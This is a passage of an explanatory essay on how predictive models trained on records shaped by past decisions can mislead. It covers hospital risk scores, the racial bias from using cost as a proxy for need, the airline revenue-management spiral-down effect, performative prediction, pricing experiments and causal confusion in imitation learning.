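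Asthma stood out because the model had the direction of the effect wrong. If good treatment had only halved the apparent danger of an illness, an expert would find the error much harder to spot. The graph would still slope upwards, as expected, but it would not show how steep the slope should have been.

Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used almost 4,000 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. They explained its predictions for three patients by looking at the six terms that added most to each person's risk. They accept that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a model this large, and recommend sorting the terms by several measures of importance. This helps experts decide where to start, but mistakes in terms further down the list could remain.

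An expert who finds a bad term still has to decide what to replace it with. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, which is wrong if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous for patients at home. Setting it above zero requires an estimate that the hospital records can't provide.

Accuracy tests can't confirm that the edit was right either. The test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, so predicting that people with asthma will do well raises a model's score, and a corrected model may score slightly lower.

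Caruana advises against removing a suspicious fact before training. Other facts in the records are often correlated with it, and a model trained without it can use them to learn much the same pattern. Wheezing, for example, was also among the 46 facts and could partly stand in for asthma. Caruana recommends keeping the suspicious fact in the data, examining what the model has learned, and then editing the result.

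Readable models still help people find errors. The pneumonia model assigned lower risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen had not been measured, probably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked healthy. A reader can see that skipping the test would not make a patient safer. In a neural network, the pattern could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A harmful score that stays accurate

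In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show that a score can harm patients and still predict well after a hospital starts using it. If nobody spots a mistake in advance, checking whether the score still predicts well may therefore not reveal it.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, to relieve symptoms and prolong life. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the hospital to give it to fewer people. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy, while in this example slow-growing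 ones do not, so the hospital now treats only patients whose lives radiotherapy doesn't prolong.

The table adds invented numbers for 500 patients with each kind of tumour.

| Alive after six months | Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | After: only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 350 of 500 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
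| All patients | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| AUC of the score | 0.65 | 0.75 |

This score has only two values, so its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of non-survivors who had fast-growing ones.

Before: (350/550 + 300/450) / 2 = 0.65

After: (350/450 + 400/550) / 2 = 0.75

The new policy leads to 100 more deaths within six months, yet the score appears to have improved. The patients who lost a useful treatment were already expected to die sooner, and withholding it widened the gap between them and the other patients.

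The proof covers a simple setting in which the score depends on one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. The hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, now treats only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome, and continues to see the same mix of patients. If the treatment doesn't reduce the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, the AUC after the change will be at least as high as before. Using the score does harm if the hospital stops treating a group that benefited from the treatment, or starts treating a group that the treatment hurts. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the score was on the old records.

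A rising AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what the score predicts and whom the hospital used to treat. In this simple setting, if outcomes have changed at all, the possibilities are:

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises, the change was | If the AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
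| Patients with the best predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at highest predicted risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at highest predicted risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The asthma rule belongs in the third row if asthma is the only feature considered. Everyone in the records had received hospital care, and the score would have restricted that care to patients at high predicted risk. If asthma patients had gone home and died there, many deaths would have been among the patients with the lowest predicted risk. Those deaths would have lowered the AUC, so this check could have exposed the mistake, but only after people had died.

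The last row includes a case where a hospital might abandon a good score. Suppose doctors start giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drug prevents many of the predicted heart attacks, the score will look less accurate because it helped doctors choose whom to treat.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations with a range of moderate effect sizes. In some harmful cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1, and this did not require a treatment whose effect differed greatly between groups. The simulations show that such cases don't need extreme conditions, but not how often they occur in real hospitals. The closest real practice the researchers mention is in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use scores to avoid intensive treatment that they expect to be futile. They don't report that this has harmed anyone.

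### Calibration before and after

Another common check is calibration, or how well the predicted risks match the actual rates. In the radiotherapy example, this check would detect the change, because the model would still predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% would now survive.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score which is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. For patients with feature x, the change in survival is:

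μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) = [π₁(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(Y = 1 | x, do(T = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | x, do(T = 0))]

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the survival rates before and after the hospital adopts the score, and π₀ and π₁ are 1 if the hospital treats this group and 0 if it does not. Y = 1 if the patient survives, and T = 1 if the patient receives the treatment. For fast-growing tumours, survival changes by (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.20, a fall of 20 percentage points.

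A score that was calibrated before the change forecasts μ₀. If it is still calibrated afterwards, it must also match μ₁, so the two rates are equal and the right-hand side is zero. Then either the hospital treats the group as it did before, or the treatment has no effect on the group's survival.

van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a score is not useful for treatment decisions, but this goes too far. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and the score would have remained calibrated. These patients would nevertheless have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not prolong their lives. The pneumonia project hoped for the same kind of result, with just as many survivors and fewer hospital stays. Stable calibration shows that the score did not change the predicted outcome, but it may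 have changed costs or side effects.

Poor calibration after the change is also ambiguous, because survival may have risen or fallen, and the score may not be the cause. If the hospital retrained the model on its new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours would drop to 20% and match the outcomes, but the hospital would still be withholding a treatment that worked.

### Testing a score on patients

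Regulators have paid more attention to whether a score predicts well than to what happens to patients when doctors use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the monitoring called for in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency was mainly of predictive performance. They recommend that hospitals also track treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a score can reveal harm, but other policies may change at the same time and affect outcomes too.

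They consider the best test a cluster randomised trial, which gives a random selection of doctors or other caregivers access to the score. The score helped if their patients do better on average than the patients of those without it.

Cooper and colleagues had proposed a similar trial for pneumonia in 1997. It would randomly choose which clinicians could see the model's advice, and every clinician could still admit anyone who seemed to need it. Randomly choosing which patients to treat at home would be unethical, because some severely ill people would go without hospital care. The trial would support the model if clinicians with access treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well as those of clinicians without access.

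Such a trial can also show that a forecast is good enough to use. In their 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which clinicians received a model's mortality predictions. This reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. The asthma rule shows why a model learned from ordinary hospital records may be unsafe, but not that every such model is.

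### Cost as a proxy for health need

A score can also mislead a hospital by predicting the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and health systems used this as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

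According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the system automatically identified patients with risk scores in the top 3% for enrolment in the programme. It flagged those from the 55th to the 96th percentile for possible enrolment, depending on their doctor's advice.

The study compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health care research foundation. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

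The difference arose because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, puts the average gap at $1,801 a year. Even a perfect forecast of cost would reproduce this gap, so making the algorithm more accurate would not have solved the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

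The study did not name the algorithm, but Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identifies Optum as its maker. Optum called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to choose patients. That is a fair point about patients whose doctors influenced the choice, but it doesn't explain why Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. It also doesn't apply to patients with scores in the top 3%, who did not need a doctor's advice to be identified.

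Past care distorted the records in both this case and the pneumonia case. Intensive care made asthma look safe, and poor access to care made sick people look cheap to treat. But the errors differed. The pneumonia models predicted the outcome doctors cared about, but under a treatment they were thinking of withdrawing. The cost algorithm predicted the wrong outcome, which would have been a mistake even if the programme had no effect on anyone's health.

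The wrong target was also easier to find and correct. Obermeyer and colleagues did not need an experiment, because they could compare the scores with diagnoses and test results that the health system already had. No such records could show how asthma patients would have fared at home. When the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%, according to the trade publication HealthExec.

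A better measure of need still doesn't show whom the programme helps. According to lecture slides for a 2025 course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the programme relies on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Many retention campaigns rely on a similar assumption about the customers most likely to leave, and it is sometimes wrong.

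## Airline seat controls that learn from their own sales

An airline updates its forecasts after every departure, using sales that its earlier forecasts helped to produce. A mistake in interpreting those sales can therefore grow from flight to flight.

Airlines sell the same seats at several fares. Holidaymakers tend to book early and look for a low fare, while business travellers tend to book late and pay more. If early customers fill the plane at the low fare, the airline has to turn away late customers who would have paid more. It therefore stops selling the low fare once the number of remaining seats falls to the *protection level*, written L.

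In 1972, Ken Littlewood of the British Overseas Airways Corporation published a rule for choosing it. If the high fare is f₁, the low fare is f₂ and D is the demand for high-fare tickets, the airline should hold back L seats, where:

P(D > L) = f₂ / f₁

At this level, the last seat held back earns as much on average as it would if sold today at the low fare. If the low fare is half the high fare, L is the median of high-fare demand.

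The rule needs a forecast of D, and airlines usually base it on past high-fare sales. But a customer willing to pay $400 will buy a $200 ticket if one is available, and the airline then records a low-fare sale. Cao, Kleywegt and Wang note in *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model* that a large share of airline customers often choose the cheapest fare available. High-fare sales therefore depend on both what customers would pay and how many cheap seats the airline offered.

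### One hundred seats and one hundred buyers

Suppose a flight has 100 seats and 100 would-be passengers, who arrive in random order. All of them would pay $200, 70 would pay $400, and everyone takes the low fare while it is open. The airline uses a simplified rule, holding back as many seats for the high fare as it sold at that fare last time. It starts by holding back 70, the number of people willing to pay $400.

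The first 30 buyers get $200 seats, although on average 21 of them would have paid $400. Of the 70 people who arrive later, 49 pay the high fare and 21 leave without buying. The airline earns 30 × $200 + 49 × $400 = $25,600. It concludes that high-fare demand is 49 and holds back 49 seats on the next flight. The table shows rounded averages.

| Flight | Seats held back | High-fare tickets sold | Forecast too high by | Seats filled | Revenue |
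|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 49 | 21 | 79 | $25,600 |
| 2 | 49 | 34 | 15 | 85 | $23,920 |
| 3 | 34 | 24 | 10 | 90 | $22,740 |
| 4 | 24 | 17 | 7 | 93 | $21,920 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 99 | $20,230 |

Revenue falls towards $20,000, the amount the airline would earn by selling every seat cheaply. Meanwhile the forecast becomes more accurate and the planes fuller, so a manager who watched those two figures would think the system was improving.

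The best policy is to hold back all 100 seats. Holding back a seat gives up a $200 sale for a 70% chance of earning $400, an average gain of $80. The airline would sell 70 tickets at $400 and earn $28,000, with 30 seats empty. Littlewood's rule led to a worse decision even with the correct figure of 70 willing buyers, because it is meant for cases where low-fare customers book first and would never pay more.

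### When the spiral occurs

Some airline practitioners knew of this pattern before *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) worked out conditions under which it occurs. The paper defines the *spiral-down effect* as a systematic fall in high-fare sales, protection levels and revenue, caused by incorrect assumptions about how customers behave.

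Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, restates their proofs. In the simplest case, every customer would pay the high fare but takes the low one if it is open, and the same number of customers arrive for every flight. The airline applies Littlewood's rule to its whole history of observed high-fare demand. It sees every customer, including those who arrive when the plane is full. What happens next depends on the number of customers:

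- If there are fewer customers than seats, the protection level never rises and reaches zero after a finite number of flights.
- If the two numbers are equal, the protection level stays where it started.
- If there are more customers than seats, the protection level rises until it equals the number of customers, because the airline counts the people it turned away as high-fare demand.

The example with 100 buyers spirals down even though the plane has exactly 100 seats, because 30 of the buyers won't pay the high fare.

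The spiral slows as sales history builds up, because new low figures have to outweigh all the old high ones. In Eijken's example, an airline has 60 seats, 50 customers and fares of 400 and 100, and it starts by holding back all 60 seats for the higher fare. Each step down takes about four times as many flights as the one before, and revenue takes until the 257th flight to fall from 20,000 to 5,000. On a daily route, that would be more than eight months, so a manager could blame the market for the decline.

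Cooper and colleagues also studied random demand. In one version, the observed demand follows a normal distribution centred on the current protection level. When the low fare is more than half the high fare, Littlewood's rule picks a number below the median, so each update tends to set the protection level lower than the last, and the level spirals down. It spirals up if the low fare is less than half the high fare. If the observed demand follows an exponential distribution instead, the level spirals down once the low fare exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the high fare. Eijken points out that real fares are often close enough together to meet the conditions for a downward spiral.

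The spiral needs both a wrong assumption and repeated updating. An earlier abstract, also called *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004), describes a flight with 100 seats where the low fare is 70% of the high one. The best protection level is 95. An airline that wrongly assumed that nobody switches between fares would choose 70 and, ignoring chance variation, earn about 8% less than the best policy. If it kept updating that level from its own sales, the level would fall to zero and the airline would earn about 29% less than the best policy.

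Forecasters have long known that bookings understate demand when seats are not on offer. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) cites methods for estimating the missing demand, which the industry calls "unconstraining". Adding back the customers who were turned away doesn't stop the protection level from falling, though. In the simplest case above, the airline saw every customer, but its protection level still fell to zero because it misclassified people who did buy.

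Eijken also simulated a version of the rule that allows for customers who would switch to a higher fare. This weakened the spiral but did not eliminate it. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) still describes the spiral as a harmful result of the main limitation of classical models, which treat demand for each fare as independent.

These results come from mathematics and simulations, so they don't measure how much money real airlines have lost. The closest evidence from a real company is in *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024), which uses internal data from a large US airline. The airline sets prices with Expected Marginal Seat Revenue, an extension of Littlewood's rule to more than two fares, using inputs from separate departments. According to the abstract, the airline used persistently biased forecasts and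 did not account for how the price of one ticket affects demand for another. Correcting one team's biases alone would have had little effect on market outcomes. An airline like this is at risk of a spiral, but biased forecasts can have other causes.

A shop that mistakes its own shortages for weak demand can similarly keep cutting its orders, which causes more shortages. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) reproduces this spiral in a simulated produce business, but calls it unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecast. That correction is less likely if orders fall slowly or nobody reviews them.

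### An accurate forecast can support a bad decision

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of forecasts that influence what they predict. One of its examples is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The harmful hospital scores are another such forecast.

Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. Perdomo and colleagues compare D(θ) to the result of an intervention, do(θ). If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its average error in use is:

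PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

This is the *performative risk*, and a model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower one. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error on the data that result from its own use:

θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Retraining a stable model on new data gives back the same model. Stability doesn't make the model optimal, because a different model would have produced different data.

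In a version of their coin example, a forecaster predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the forecast influences the coin so that the true probability is 0.7 + 0.1θ. The stable forecast is 72.2%, because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 75%, which makes the true probability 72.5%. This forecast is 2.5 percentage points too high, but the coin is easier to predict because heads is more likely.

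Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well-behaved enough and a small change in the model affects the data only slightly. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that the two can otherwise be far apart, and develop ways to minimise performative risk directly.

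However, all this depends on what ℓ measures. In the example with 100 buyers, let θ be both the forecast of high-fare sales and the number of seats held back. Average sales are then 0.7θ. Each retraining cuts the forecast by 30%, so it converges to zero, the only stable forecast. Zero is also performatively optimal if ℓ is the squared forecasting error, since an airline that holds back no seats sells no high-fare tickets and its forecast is perfect. Yet holding back no seats is the worst possible decision for revenue. If ℓ were lost revenue, the optimum would be to hold back all 100 seats. The theory can guarantee a nearly optimal forecast without guaranteeing a good decision, because forecasting error is only a proxy for revenue.

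### Prices from records and from experiments

To escape the spiral, the airline has to know how sales would change if it offered fewer cheap seats or charged different prices. Economists often summarise how sales respond to price as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. They have many methods for estimating elasticities from ordinary sales records, and a supermarket experiment tested whether these methods work.

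Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos worked with a grocery chain in the American Midwest for *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (2024). For 35 weeks from July 2019, the chain set random prices for 409 products, including cheese, pasta and sweets, at 82 test stores. Each new price was typically the old one multiplied by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2, and some prices stayed the same for several weeks. The experiment produced 389,890 random prices. The chain continued to set prices as usual at 34 control stores.

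| Average elasticity | Test stores | Control stores |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment, with the chain's usual prices | −2.05 | −1.63 |
| During the experiment | −0.34 (random prices) | −1.97 (usual prices) |

Customers seemed far less sensitive to price when prices were random. If the elasticity is −1.97 at every price, as the chain's records suggested, raising prices by 10% reduces revenue by about 9%. If it is −0.34, as the experiment suggested, the same increase raises revenue by more than 6%. A pricing system trained on the records would therefore recommend cutting prices to increase revenue, although the experiment favoured raising them.

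Bray and colleagues suspect that the chain's pricing habits explain the difference. For example, managers may offer discounts when customers are already keen to buy, which would make demand a confounder. Adjusting for promotions more than halved the estimated bias, but a large gap remained. The researchers also compared sales just before and after each price change, and tried using wholesale prices to isolate price changes unrelated to demand. None of the corrections reliably closed the gap.

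Estimates from the supermarket's records consistently exaggerated the response, while those from the Facebook records erred in both directions. Scaling down all the supermarket estimates by a single correction would not have worked, because the gap between test and control stores during the experiment ranged from 0.25 for facial tissues to 2.30 for pasta sauce.

Reviewing a later version, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (2026), Roemheld argues that the experimental figures are hard to believe because they imply opportunities for profit far larger than the industry's margins. Another reviewer suggests that part of the gap may come from forcing the response to prices into too simple a curve. The gap persisted when Bray and colleagues checked different price levels, larger and smaller price changes, and response times of up to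 three months. But their results can't show how many customers would leave if a shop stayed expensive for years, so the figure of −0.34 is a poor basis for a large permanent price rise. The records were still a poor guide to what customers did when prices changed at random.

Automated pricing doesn't remove this problem. *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* (Constantin, 2026) reports that airlines from Delta to Virgin Atlantic are adopting AI systems that continuously adjust fares to demand. Some airlines used to use rules of thumb, such as raising fares by 20% once a flight was a quarter full. The new systems change prices more often, but if they raise fares whenever demand is strong, their records will link high fares with strong sales. More price changes help to estimate how customers respond to fares only if some of the changes are unrelated to demand.

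### Varying prices on purpose

A system that always charges the price it currently estimates to be best may never correct its errors. *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (Gatti Pinheiro, Defoin-Platel and Regin, 2022) explains that such a system's prices can vary so little that its estimates never reach the true values, however much data it collects. The paper calls this "incomplete learning". It also cites research which found that a 20% error in estimating customers' sensitivity to price can reduce an airline's revenue by up to 4%.

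Their solution is to choose fares partly for what they will teach the airline. The method they build on scores each fare f as follows:

U(f) = R(f) − η × σ(f) / φ

R(f) is the expected revenue, φ is the estimated sensitivity to price, and σ(f) is how uncertain that estimate would still be after the airline charged f. The weight η determines how much revenue the airline will give up to learn more, and it shrinks over time. Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues adapted this method to an airline that sells seats on many flights at once and learns from all of them.

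A simulation compared the new system with an ordinary one, using ten fares from $50 to $230 and an average of only four potential customers per flight. On a scale where random fares score 0% and perfect knowledge of customers' price sensitivity scores 100%, the ordinary system scored 71% and the new one 78%. Revenue fell again when the new system gave learning too much weight. In one case where the best fare was $110, the ordinary system charged $90 or less 38% of the time. The simulation was simpler than a real airline because planes had unlimited seats and the system was given the number of customers who would arrive.

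In the example with 100 buyers, the cost of experimenting depends on how good the current policy is. If the airline already holds back all 100 seats, selling every seat cheaply on a random 5% of flights loses $8,000 on each of those flights. That averages $400 per flight across all flights, or 1.4% of revenue. For an airline at the bottom of the spiral, experimenting is profitable, because each flight on which it holds back all the seats earns $8,000 more.

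Small variations may be too small for the airline to learn from. If revenue varies by chance from flight to flight with a standard deviation of $4,000, a handful of flights at each level is usually enough to detect a difference of $8,000, but detecting the $80 gained by holding back one more seat would take about 39,000 flights at each level. *Close the Gaps* (2011) recommends that firms experiment and earn in one continuous process, because time spent only on testing prices leaves less time to profit from the results.

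Random variation breaks the loop only if the airline analyses the results correctly. Pooling high-fare sales from all flights into a single estimate of demand would repeat the original mistake, so the airline has to compare revenue at different protection levels. Even this comparison can mislead if customers move between flights. Someone who finds Monday's flight expensive may buy a cheap seat on Tuesday instead. The airline then loses less from Monday's policy than Monday's revenue alone suggests, and some of Tuesday's gain is not new business. Varying the policy by week or route instead of by flight would reduce this problem but leave fewer independent comparisons.

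## Driving policies learned from recordings

A car that learns from recordings of human drivers has data that reflect those drivers' decisions, whereas an airline's sales records reflect the airline's own earlier decisions. The car has problems when it starts making decisions itself.

*Imitation learning* trains a model to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. In the simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, each training example pairs what the expert saw with what the expert did, and the model learns to predict the action from what the expert saw. In use, the system carries out the action the model predicts. Developers don't have to define a reward or let an untrained car practise in traffic.

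*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard masked. In the recordings, the light is almost always on when the driver is braking, so the first model learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second model has to base its braking on the pedestrian, and it drives well. The extra information makes the first model drive worse because it treats an effect of braking as the cause, an error that researchers call *causal confusion*.

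### Experiments with a misleading input

De Haan and colleagues tested this idea in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper) and playing three Atari games. In one version of each task, they added the expert's previous action to the model's input, printing it on the screen as a number in the games. In the other version, the input contained random noise in place of that action or, in the games, only the ordinary screen.

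Both models predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. When their predictions were used to choose actions, the model without the extra input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The model with the extra input needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the model with the extra input predicted the recorded actions better than the other model but scored lower in the game.

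De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of its two models received the car's past positions as input.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The number of collisions varied widely, but every measure of actual driving favoured the model that predicted the recordings less well.

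### Testing which inputs are causes

The recordings could not show which inputs to ignore. In MountainCar, the previous action provided 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two real causes provided 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Once de Haan and colleagues accounted for the previous state and action, none of the three provided more than 0.03 bits, so a standard causal discovery method would have identified none of them as a cause.

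Their remedy is to test the possibilities by intervention:

1. Assume that each input either is or isn't a cause of the expert's actions. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible causal structures. Train a single network on the demonstrations, hiding a random set of inputs each time, so that it learns a policy for every structure.
2. Test some of these policies. One way is to find the situations where they disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. The other is to let the policies act and record the total reward from each run.
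3. Use the results to give each input a weight, and favour structures with highly weighted inputs in later tests. This avoids testing every structure, which would be impossible for Pong, where 30 inputs give more than a billion.

In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. Trial runs also improved the scores in all three games. Expert queries recovered only part of the loss in MountainCar and Hopper, and they did not work in the games.

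The method needs each input to describe a separate feature of the situation, and it did worse when the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs together. Camera images don't separate features this way, so for the games the researchers first trained another model to compress each image into a short list of features. They tested the method only on tasks where they had added the misleading input themselves.

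### A rival diagnosis

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that the cause is *covariate shift*, a change in the situations the model encounters. A human driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. If the model brakes by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input, and it brakes again. It soon reaches situations that the human driver never demonstrated.

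Spencer and colleagues point out that the supposed confounder in de Haan's experiments, the previous state and action, was fully visible to the learner. With that information, a flexible enough model with unlimited demonstrations of every situation would learn the right behaviour. For example, it would see enough cases where a pedestrian appears while the brake light is off to learn that the driver responds to the pedestrian. Spencer and colleagues therefore blame limited data or an overly restricted model. They report that cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated experiments from earlier papers, including de Haan's, with better training and different models.

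The best-known cure is an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on these corrections too. Suppose that a model chooses wrongly with probability ε at each of T steps. In the worst case, the number of errors is at most:

Cloning: T²ε

DAgger: Tε

The first bound is larger because one error can lead to unfamiliar situations where the model makes more. With an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, cloning could go wrong at every step, while DAgger would average at most one error. This assumes a single mistake does limited damage. DAgger can also take a lot of an expert's time. De Haan and colleagues found that it needed hundreds of corrections in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to match their method, which used far fewer.

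Spencer and colleagues think that many problems can be solved without live corrections from the expert. If the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, more demonstrations are enough. If it can't, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner will reach, a simulator can show which demonstrations deserve more weight. The learner needs live corrections when it reaches situations the expert never visited.

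However, Spencer and colleagues accept that a real confounder, something the expert knows but the learner can't see, would cause failure even with unlimited demonstrations.

### When a model treats its own action as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this case with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so a model trained on the expert's choices, without access to what the expert knew, learns that each box is the correct choice half the time.

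Suppose that the model now has to choose for itself and picks the left box at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

P(prize on left | A = left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Here A is the choice of box. The calculation is correct for someone watching the expert, who would open the left box only if the prize were there. But the model's own choice was random and carries no information about the prize:

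P(prize on left | do(A = left)) = P(prize on left) = ½

The model predicts a prize with certainty when the true chance is one half. It would have been just as certain if it had picked the right box. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. In their introduction, an imaginary chatbot keeps telling a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, although the customer has repeatedly corrected it.

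The remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions and what it sees afterwards as evidence. The next action then comes from:

P(next action | do(past actions), past observations)

If the model opens the left box and finds a frog, it can learn from the frog, but it must not learn anything from having chosen the left box. To apply this rule, the model has to know the causal structure. If someone always put the prize in the chosen box after the choice was made, the model would be right to be certain that the prize was there. The problem also disappears if the model can see where the prize is, because its choice then gives it no new information.

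A car can make the same mistake over many steps. If it brakes for no reason, it may treat its own braking as a sign that the driver it imitates had seen a hazard, and keep braking.

### Evidence that separates the diagnoses

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested repeated choices with a simulated five-lever machine. One lever is right in each round, and the expert is told which but sometimes pulls the wrong one. The learner isn't told, but after each pull it gets a good or bad signal, which is sometimes wrong.

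Suppose the expert pulls the right lever 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time, and that 20% of signals are wrong. The learner pulls its first lever at random and gets a bad signal. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the pull is evidence of 36 to 1 (90% against 2.5%) for that lever over any other, while the bad signal is evidence of only 4 to 1 against it. The learner's estimate that the lever is right rises from 20% to 69%. If it correctly ignores its own choice, the estimate falls to 6%.

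In the settings where the learner that made this mistake failed, it kept pulling its first lever, and even after 2,000 pulls it was right only one time in five, the same as guessing. The learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. A small change in the error rates could determine whether the first learner failed. If only 1% of signals were wrong in the example above, a bad signal would count 99 to 1 against the lever, which would outweigh the mistake.

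The learners calculated these probabilities exactly from the expert's known behaviour, so a shortage of demonstrations can't explain the failure. More varied demonstrations can solve the problem if the recordings contain everything that influenced the expert, as in de Haan's experiments, but more demonstrations of the same kind won't help if the expert used hidden information. In both cases, it can help to let the learner act and learn from the results, provided that it can work out any hidden information from what happens and recover from its early mistakes, which in a car may include crashes.

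Recent work on robots supports the explanation based on unfamiliar situations. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password, which required remembering how many buttons it had already pressed. They then added training that explicitly taught the model to track this number. Tracking improved on unseen expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts tracking accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate from 56% to 19%. If the model had merely been relying on the wrong feature, the added training should have helped.

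Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to the demonstrations, which covered too few of the histories that a robot creates when it makes mistakes. They give the policy only a few key moments from the past, such as each button press, because these look much the same whether an expert or a clumsy robot is acting. On real robots, the success rate was 70% higher than with the best alternative they tested.

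Researchers often use a program with full knowledge of a simulated world as the expert that the learner imitates. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) note in *LEAD* that such experts react to road users hidden from the learner's sensors, so the learner sees the expert brake for no visible reason. Limiting what the expert knew and giving the learner a clearer description of the route improved the learner's driving in the CARLA simulator.

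### What an agent must know to cope with change

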